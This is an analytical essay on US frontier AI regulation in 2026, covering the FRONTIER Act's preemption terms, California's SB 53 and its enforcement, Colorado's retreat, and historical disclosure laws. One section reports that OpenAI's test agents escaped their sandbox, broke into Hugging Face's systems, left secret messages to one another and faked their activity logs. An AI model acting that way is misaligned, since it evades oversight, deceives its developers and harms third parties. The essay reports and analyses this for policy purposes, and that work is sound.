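On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier AI provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. The bill's preemption clause covered fewer subjects than the draft's but had no expiry date, though some later accounts wrongly attribute the draft's three-year limit to it.

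Under Section 9(b), no state may "adopt or enforce" any requirement that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits or verification, or incident reporting. The words "adopt or enforce" fit existing laws as well as future ones, and according to the summary from Trahan's office, the clause is aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois act. California could still argue that a law already in force imposes nothing new, because the bill does not define "new."

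The three areas do not include a ban on unsafe release, a shutdown duty or liability for damages, and the bill expressly preserves general laws that don't target AI developers. Read literally, it would therefore stop states from requiring audits, the only binding provision any state has enacted, but still let them try the release bans, shutdown duties and liability rules that no state has enacted. That freedom might be of little use, because the bill would also forbid states from requiring developers to obtain certification before release, and a court might decide that a state release ban conflicted with the federal system for suspending dangerous models.

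In exchange, the bill offered more than the June draft. It would have required a yearly compliance audit of companies with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. These thresholds would have covered young companies that spend heavily before they earn much, which the revenue test in the state laws misses. The largest developers would also have needed continuous outside assessment of whether their safety measures were adequate. Fines could have reached $1 million a day, and state attorneys general could have chosen to receive reports and sue for penalties.

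The outside organizations would have been almost completely immune from lawsuits over a disaster involving a model they had assessed. Only people seriously injured by an organization's willful misconduct, or representatives of those killed or seriously injured by it, could have sued, and they would have needed clear and convincing evidence. This immunity might have attracted more firms into auditing, but it would have removed one of their reasons to be careful.

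As introduced, the FRONTIER Act imposed stricter duties than any state's law, which is evidence against critics' fear that Congress would simply make California's weak law the national maximum. But sponsors can bargain a federal bill down, just as Wiener, Gounardes and Bores did with their state bills. If the federal sponsors had given up the audits and kept the preemption clause, the bill would have set the kind of weak national maximum that critics feared.

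### From a ceiling to a floor

On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a revised bill with what she called "floor preemption", which would override state laws weaker than the federal one but keep more protective ones. The revised bill would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors, according to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan had not released the full text by the end of the month.

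| | June 2026 draft | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Trahan's outline, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws it would displace | Laws specifically regulating AI development | New duties on disclosure, audits and incident reporting | Less protective laws |
| Expiry of preemption | After three years | None | Not yet clear |
| Outside checks | Independent verification of large developers | Yearly audits, plus continuous assessment of the largest developers | Additional audits covering AI systems that help build new ones |
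| Republican co-author | Obernolte | Obernolte | None yet |

Under a federal floor, someone has to decide whether a state's law is more protective than the federal one. That is easy if the two differ only in a reporting deadline. It is harder if federal law requires reports of stolen weights within 72 hours, while a state requires them within 24 hours but only if someone has been hurt. The state's rule is faster but covers fewer events. Until the text is published, nobody can tell whether a court, a federal official or the state would make that decision.

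The elections of 3 November explain much of the change. Democrats won both chambers of the Congress that meets in January 2027, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. House Democrats then elected Lieu as their caucus chair. He has said he would reject a bill that prevents states from exceeding federal standards, and he is drafting an auditing and disclosure bill that would set minimum standards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

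A ceiling is now much less likely to pass the House, but Democrats can't enact a floor alone. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to end debate, so four Republicans would have to agree. Trump could still veto the result, and Democrats are far short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override him. Jung (2026) argued in June, in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, that preemption would need bipartisan compromise in any case. A floor would do very little for Republicans who wanted to free companies from state rules.

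A federal floor would not give industry much either, because companies would still have to comply with any stricter state laws. At a panel on 1 December, Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association said the real question was whether there would be "a harmonized national approach". Companies might accept a floor if it was strong enough that few states exceeded it, which is roughly what Butler recommended at the same event.

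The most likely result in the short term is no federal law. Neither Butler nor Fiefia expected Congress to pass comprehensive AI legislation within a year (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). In September, Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December. If the FRONTIER Act does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

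That leaves the states free to act, and the elections probably widened their options. Democrats gained six governorships, bringing their total to 30, and took full control of six more state governments. Fiefia plans to bring back his Utah bill and said lawmakers there are considering whether to make audits mandatory. Those blocking action in Utah are still Republicans, so the renewed effort there is not just an effect of Democratic gains.

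The elections are weaker evidence that voters want audits. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice of candidates, but many local campaigns were about the data centers themselves. Landes counts about 45 ballot measures on data centers. About 33 restrictive measures passed, mostly because voters worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure.

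More state laws would also change the negotiations over federal preemption. "The longer you wait, the harder it gets to do preemption", Jung said in May, as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026). More states would have laws to defend, but companies would also gain more from a single standard and might concede more to get it. An easily copied first law could therefore help to win larger concessions in exchange for a federal ceiling, provided that later states add to it as Illinois did.

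### Colorado's strict law

Colorado's experience suggests that a binding provision can still be at risk after a governor signs it, though critics of the concessions sometimes assume otherwise. In May 2024 the state enacted a law requiring AI developers, and businesses that use AI for important decisions about jobs, loans or housing, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed it but publicly expressed reservations. Legislators later postponed its start from February to June 2026.

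The law never took effect. On 14 May 2026, Polis signed a replacement based on notices. EPIC complained that the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had both sued over the original law, but no court had ruled.

Trump had also singled out Colorado in his executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He claimed that the state's ban on algorithmic discrimination might force AI models to "produce false results". The retreat therefore had several possible causes, including federal pressure, the lawsuits, business opposition and a governor who had doubted the law from the start.

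A long delay before a strict law takes effect makes it easier to undo, because opponents have time to organize before anyone has seen any benefit from it. The Illinois audit requirement faces the same risk, since it begins about 18 months after Pritzker signed the bill, compared with about 20 months for Colorado's original law. But the Illinois requirement has support from OpenAI and Anthropic and applies to a handful of very large companies. Colorado's law covered employers, lenders and many other businesses that don't build frontier models, so it had far more potential opponents.

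Colorado lost time by starting with strict provisions instead of disclosure. Its original law imposed nothing for two years, while SB 53 took effect three months after Newsom signed it. Critics can reply that Colorado still has a notice-based law, but the delay left it worse off than if it had started with disclosure. Colorado is good evidence that enacting strict provisions does not guarantee they will last, but it does not show that a state that starts with disclosure will add strict provisions later.

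### Older laws that began with disclosure

In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil examined 18 American and international disclosure policies, including those covering corporate financial reports, nutrition labels, toxic releases and restaurant hygiene grades. They found that disclosure changes behavior when people can easily use the information in decisions they already make, and when companies notice and respond to those decisions. For example, a diner can see a poor grade in a restaurant's window and eat elsewhere, and the owner soon notices the lost business. Often, the information disclosed was too incomplete, confusing or irrelevant to change behavior in this way.

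Frontier AI frameworks look unpromising by this standard. Few people choose a chatbot by comparing companies' precautions against biological weapons, and the victims of a catastrophe might never have been customers. The frameworks can still help insurers, large corporate customers, journalists and legislators, who have the time and expertise to read them.

Fung, Graham and Weil also found that disclosure policies tend to begin as political compromises with serious gaps. Some improve over time and others stagnate. American financial disclosure rules grew stricter after successive scandals, and Congress strengthened them again in 2002 after the energy company Enron collapsed. Their work therefore supports the idea that a weak first law is a base to build on only if someone keeps improving it, which often happens after a crisis.

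American drug law is the most encouraging of the older examples. The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 banned adulterated and misbranded medicines and required labels to disclose certain dangerous ingredients, such as morphine and alcohol. It did not require manufacturers to test medicines for safety. In 1911 the Supreme Court held that the ban on misbranding did not cover false claims about what a medicine could cure. Congress extended the ban to such claims the next year, but prosecutors had to prove intent to defraud, which was difficult.

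A bill to replace the 1906 act reached Congress in 1933 and stalled for years. In 1937 a company sold Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent, without testing it for safety. The medicine killed more than 100 people, many of them children. In June 1938 Congress required manufacturers to show that new drugs were safe before selling them.

This took 32 years and a disaster, but the 1906 law helped in two ways. It had provided the government with inspectors and chemists, who traced the medicine and seized what remained. They had to do so on a technicality: the product was misbranded because it was called an elixir but contained no alcohol. That absurd ground for the seizure made it obvious what the law lacked. Reformers also had a bill ready when the disaster came.

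Both sides can take a warning from the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976. The Act went beyond disclosure. Manufacturers had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency before making new chemicals, and the agency could restrict any chemical that posed an "unreasonable risk". But roughly 60,000 chemicals already in use could stay on the market without new tests, and the agency had to choose the least burdensome restriction that would work. In 1991 a federal appeals court threw out most of the agency's asbestos ban, largely because the agency had not shown that milder measures would fail.

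Congress did not substantially repair the Toxic Substances Control Act until 2016, 40 years after passing it. States had begun to restrict chemicals themselves, and manufacturers came to prefer a credible national system to a growing set of state rules. No single disaster forced the change. The new law made it easier for the agency to act and gave manufacturers some protection from state restrictions. Obernolte and Trahan proposed a similar exchange for AI.

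The act's long failure supports the critics' fear that a weak law can last for decades. It also shows that a strict-sounding standard can achieve little if the regulator can't use it. The release bans in SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act also depended on whether a risk was unreasonable, though they did not require the state to choose the least burdensome remedy.

Neither history is strong evidence of how likely the frontier AI laws are to be strengthened. Drug law is a famous case because Congress eventually made it strict, and the chemicals act is famous because it stayed weak for so long, so people can cite whichever one supports their view. Even the 18 policies in *Full Disclosure* were prominent ones that governments had already enacted. It is also impossible to observe what would have happened without the first law. If the 1906 act had failed to pass, Congress might have required safety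 tests for drugs before 1938, or it might have waited longer.

A fair test would take every weak first law in a field, including the forgotten ones, and count those that legislators had strengthened after a fixed number of years. It would then compare the places that passed these laws with similar places that waited for a stronger bill. Frontier AI laws cannot be compared this way until several more legislatures have amended a first law or held out for a stricter one.

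## What the enacted laws have achieved so far

By early December 2026, California's SB 53 had been in force for eleven months. The New York and Illinois laws had yet to take effect, so California is the only place to look for results. There is no public record of a penalty or lawsuit under SB 53. The state has sued OpenAI over a cyberattack by the company's own AI agents, but under much older laws.

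### Published plans and the first complaint

The best-known developers had published safety plans before SB 53 required them. In December 2025, Anthropic wrote an additional plan, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with the law. No state agency has published a review of these documents. At a hearing on 10 August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, whose committee had tried to add an audit to the bill, said, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local. Compliance is hard to judge because the law does not assign anyone outside the companies to check it.

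The Future of Life Institute grades nine AI companies twice a year. In its latest index, the institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger points, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The institute campaigns for stricter rules, but anyone can check this finding against the published texts.

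In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first prominent allegation that a company had broken SB 53. It claimed that OpenAI had violated its own framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had treated the model as reaching its "high" threshold for cybersecurity risk. Fortune (2026) reported that at that level the framework calls for special safeguards against a model that acts deceptively, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before release.

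OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It reads the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only if a model with high cyber capability can also work on its own for long periods, and it believed that GPT-5.3-Codex could not. Its safety report on the model had tried to clarify this point.

If OpenAI's reading is correct, it complied with its framework, but if the Midas Project's is, it did not and could owe up to $1 million. A third possibility is that the safety report changed the framework rather than clarified it, in which case OpenAI would have had to publish a revised framework with a justification. The Attorney General has not publicly taken a position on any of this.

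The episode is some of the better evidence for SB 53. An outside group compared OpenAI's conduct with its written promise, and the company had to answer an accusation of breaking the law rather than of hypocrisy. But OpenAI had voluntarily published a framework for years, so the group could have made the same comparison without SB 53. The law added the threat of a penalty, which has little value until someone imposes one.

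The dispute may also encourage companies to make vaguer commitments. OpenAI was vulnerable to challenge because its framework tied particular safeguards to a particular threshold. If it had promised only to consider suitable precautions, the Midas Project would have had nothing to cite. An auditor with access to OpenAI's records could have determined which safeguards were in place, but would still have had to interpret the same ambiguous sentence.

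California has been preparing to enforce its AI laws. *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, by Hirst and Hossain, describes the Attorney General's plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". These staff could check public claims more closely, but SB 53 gives them no right to see the unredacted frameworks.

### Whether OpenAI had to report the July 2026 attack

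In July 2026, during an internal test of how well OpenAI's models could hack, AI agents escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. The Governor's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports under SB 53. At the August hearing, Jonathan Snow of that office said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

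The table shows how the law's categories apply to the attack, both in the July 2025 draft and as enacted. The recorded cuts to the bill did not change the categories for loss of control and deception, so the draft probably treated them as the enacted law does.

| Category | July 2025 draft | As enacted | The attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their theft | Reportable without injury | Only if it causes death or bodily injury | No public account of stolen frontier model weights |
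| Harm from a catastrophic risk | More than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, before the committee's July amendments lowered 100 to 50 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | No reported harm near this scale |
| Loss of control of a model | Probably only if it causes death or bodily injury | Only if it causes death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control, but nobody was hurt |
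| Deceiving the developer to get around its controls or monitoring | Probably reportable without injury | Reportable without injury, under conditions | Arguable |
| Model first reaches one of the developer's danger thresholds | Reportable | No duty | Not an intrusion, but relevant earlier |

Only the deception category leaves real doubt under the enacted law. It applies only if a frontier model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The research organization METR, which investigated the attack, found that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which seems to satisfy the first condition.

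The deception must also occur outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED reads the law too broadly when it takes it to exclude the kind of test OpenAI was running. The exclusion appears only in the deception category and covers only tests designed to elicit deception of the developer. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. As KQED points out, the models had instructions to hack but none to leave the test environment or attack another company.

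The last condition is the hardest to satisfy. The deception must demonstrate a materially greater risk of a catastrophe on the scale that the table gives for the enacted law. OpenAI could argue that escaping one flawed test environment is far from a disaster of that size. However, the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the company called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can now work around technical controls and take dangerous actions that no human directed. That description is hard to reconcile with the view that the attack revealed no material increase in risk.

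Snow's conclusion was therefore defensible but not obviously right. He reached it before METR published its findings in late August. The Office of Emergency Services later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but it does not explain why the deception category did not cover this incident.

The July 2025 draft would probably have led to the same argument. Its broader rule on stolen weights would have helped only if the agents had reached the weights of a covered model. Its rule on thresholds would have mattered more, because OpenAI would probably have had to notify the state in February, when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as a high cyber risk. The state could have learned the same thing from the company's public safety report, but an official notice might have prompted someone to ask how OpenAI was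 containing its next models. The draft put the Attorney General in charge of the reporting system, according to a committee analysis by the California State Assembly (2025), so the notice would have gone to that office.

No public record shows that OpenAI filed a report under SB 53. The company itself announced the attack on 21 July, and a spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had been in touch with law enforcement and other government authorities. A formal report would have added little, because SB 53 mainly requires the date, a short description, the reason the event qualifies and whether it involved a model in internal use. The state would also have kept the report confidential.

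Reports of earlier events would have been more useful. OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, and Reuters later connected OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website that month. Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover that incident either. A broader reporting rule could have warned the state about two months before the attack on Hugging Face.

Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the July attack, and he is probably right. The vetoed bill required developers to report certain failures within 72 hours if they demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. These included a model acting on its own without a user's request and a critical failure of the developer's controls. OpenAI could have disputed whether the risk had demonstrably risen, but the lack of injuries would not have excused it from reporting. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a sponsor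 of SB 53, went further, saying SB 1047's audits and safety duties could have helped prevent such incidents. That is much harder to establish, since a yearly audit might have missed the flaw the agents exploited.

Wiener still defends the law he got enacted. He told KQED that he had worked hard with the governor on a bill "that is meaningful and impactful, and that he would sign". This is the closest he has come in public to saying that Newsom limited what the bill could contain, though he did not name any provision the governor refused.

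Bauer-Kahan said at the hearing that when SB 53 passed, it was "no secret" that no company's models met its reporting thresholds. If so, legislators knew when they enacted the rule that it might produce no reports at first. New York copied most of SB 53's reporting categories, so its shorter 72-hour deadline would not have settled whether OpenAI had to report the attack.

### The lawsuit under older laws

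California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the attack and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September. On 16 November he sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, one claim alleges unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices under the state's Unfair Competition Law, and the other alleges that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance. Neither claim was brought directly under SB 53.

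Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices and knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. He wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. No court has ruled on the allegations.

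According to IBTimes UK, the complaint cites OpenAI's admission to Bonta's office that it lost control of agents in tests more than 80 times. Most of these incidents may have been minor, but the public has learned more from this admission than from any report under SB 53. The Attorney General's office says it doesn't know the full extent because OpenAI has not answered its "detailed questions".

Bonta is seeking small penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted one violation per incident for each of the two named defendants, 80 incidents would total $400,000, although courts can count violations in other ways. The penalty for a single violation of SB 53 can reach $1 million, so Bonta had a financial reason to use that law if he thought he could prove a violation. But the older laws also allow court orders and the recovery of profits, which SB 53 does not,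 so his decision not to use SB 53 is only weak evidence that OpenAI complied with it.

The lawsuit weakens the claim that dropping SB 1047's liability provisions left developers unaccountable. SB 53 left other law in place, and the Attorney General is now suing under that other law. Critics can reply that he has to persuade a court that testing an AI model can be a public nuisance. SB 1047 would have given him a more direct claim, with injunctions and damages, against developers who failed to take reasonable care.

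SB 53 also deserves little credit for the investigation. Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* reports that Iowa's attorney general led 15 states, including Alabama, Arkansas, Texas and Utah, in asking OpenAI for information about the attack. None of these five states has a frontier AI law like California's.

### Anthropic's dropped pledge to pause

The attack tested SB 53's definition of reportable events. Anthropic's February 2026 revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will manage risks from its models, tested the part of the law that lets developers write their own rules. The company had earlier pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but the revised policy no longer commits it to pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

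SB 53 did not prevent this, because it lets a large developer weaken its framework without the state's permission as long as the developer publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law sets no standard for a good justification, so a true statement that competitors have not paused would be enough.

The deadline for publishing a change also runs from the date the change is made, so the public may learn of it late. A company that weakened its framework on 1 March would have until 31 March to publish the new text. It might release a model before then under rules nobody outside the company had seen, although the state could argue that the old framework still bound the company until the new one was published.

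Even this duty may not have applied to Anthropic's change. The company uses its Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and treats the Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary policy. If the pledge to pause was never in the compliance framework, breaking it would not have violated the duty to follow that framework, and removing it did not require a published justification. A company can thus avoid legal enforcement of its most demanding promises by keeping them in a separate document.

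A company can reasonably keep its voluntary policy separate from its enforceable document. If it risked a fine for breaking any promise, it might make none beyond the legal minimum, and a voluntary policy lets it set more ambitious goals. But this separation weakens the argument that SB 53 turned voluntary commitments into law, because it did so only for commitments that developers chose to put in the enforceable document.

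Anthropic supported SB 53, telling California legislators in 2025 that the law would make companies less likely to cut back their safety programs under competitive pressure. Within two months of the law taking effect, Anthropic itself had made one of its own pledges conditional on its competitive position. SB 53 may still discourage smaller or less visible cutbacks, but that effect would be hard to observe.

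A compliance audit like the one in Illinois would not have stopped Anthropic either. The auditor would have checked whether the company followed its current compliance framework, and could not have objected that another policy had once contained stronger commitments. A release ban would have made more difference because it would be in the statute, which a developer cannot revise.

### Whether SB 53 has produced evidence for later laws

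Woodside, who defends SB 53 as "evidence-generating policy," predicts that legislators will learn from companies' disclosures which stricter rules they need. This defense does not depend on the law preventing harm in its first year. *Trust but Verify*, by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, gives the fullest recent version of the argument and is also a guide to putting SB 53 into practice. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published it in November 2026.

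Singer and colleagues present SB 53 as a way to ease the dilemma of acting too early or too late. The law relies on companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies verify their claims. Singer and colleagues call it "a critical first step" but want California to do more to support outside evaluation, ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research.

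Three contributors to the report now work for the companies and agencies concerned. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the California working group that first proposed this approach, is now at Anthropic. Dean Ball, a member of the advisory group, has moved to OpenAI. Michael Chen, another of the writers, now works at California's Office of Emergency Services. The report discloses these moves and says all three finished their work on it beforehand. These ties are a reason to read its praise of SB 53 with some caution, but they make its call for better incident reporting more persuasive, because such reporting would burden Anthropic and OpenAI.

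The evidence that reached legislators and the public in 2026 came mostly through other channels.

| Evidence | Source | Did SB 53 require it? |
|---|---|---|
| The attack on Hugging Face | Announcements by Hugging Face and OpenAI | Not according to the state |
| Secret messages and faked logs | Investigators whom OpenAI chose to admit | No |
| More than 80 losses of control | OpenAI's statements to the Attorney General | No sign that it did |
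| Dangerous abilities found before release | Companies' reports on new models | Yes, for new frontier models, though many companies already published them |

The last row is the best support for Woodside's argument. In Illinois, Scott Wisor cited three companies' own findings about biological weapons. SB 53 now requires large developers to summarize such assessments when they release a new frontier model. The law may therefore have preserved a source of evidence that companies could otherwise have withdrawn, but there is no sign that it led to the findings Wisor cited.

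The investigation of the attack shows how much companies still control. OpenAI limited the two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to events between 26 June and 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had investigated and fixed the problem. These limits are understandable, because there would have been no outside investigation without OpenAI's consent, but they excluded the questions legislators wanted answered.

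SB 53 includes little of the verification that Singer and colleagues describe. It protects employees who report dangers and requires large developers to send the state confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, by default every three months. It provides no auditor to check those summaries. They could be valuable, because one of the models in the July attack was unreleased and in internal testing, but nobody outside the government has been able to tell whether they have influenced any official.

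No bill discussed here is known to have relied on a report filed under SB 53. In a September letter, a bipartisan group of attorneys general, including Bonta, urged Congress to regulate large AI models, citing recent incidents at several companies and warnings from insiders, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

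The summer's public incidents also seem to have influenced Newsom. He signed an executive order after them calling for research into a "kill switch" for rogue AI agents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Two years earlier he had vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. OpenAI, which had opposed that bill, has called for strengthening SB 53.

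Legislators did not need an attack to learn that the definition in SB 53's reporting rule left out serious events, because critics had objected to the injury requirement for stolen weights before Newsom signed the bill. Defenders can still argue, with some justification, that the law's failure to cover the attack was useful evidence of where the rule was too narrow. Newsom's spokesperson told Mission Local that the law "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs", and legislators had only three weeks between the August hearing and the end of their session.

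It is too early to say that the evidence argument has failed. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish yearly anonymized information on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, and the Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions. If no company has reported a qualifying incident, the Office's publication will contain very little. The Department's recommendations could matter more, since they give legislators a scheduled occasion to widen those definitions.

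A lawsuit over another California law could reduce the evidence available. Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, argues that AB 2013 violates the First Amendment by requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear an appeals court ruling could undermine AI transparency laws across the country. SB 53 is open to the same kind of argument because it also compels companies to publish information. A requirement that companies be able to shut down their models would be less vulnerable because it regulates conduct rather than speech.
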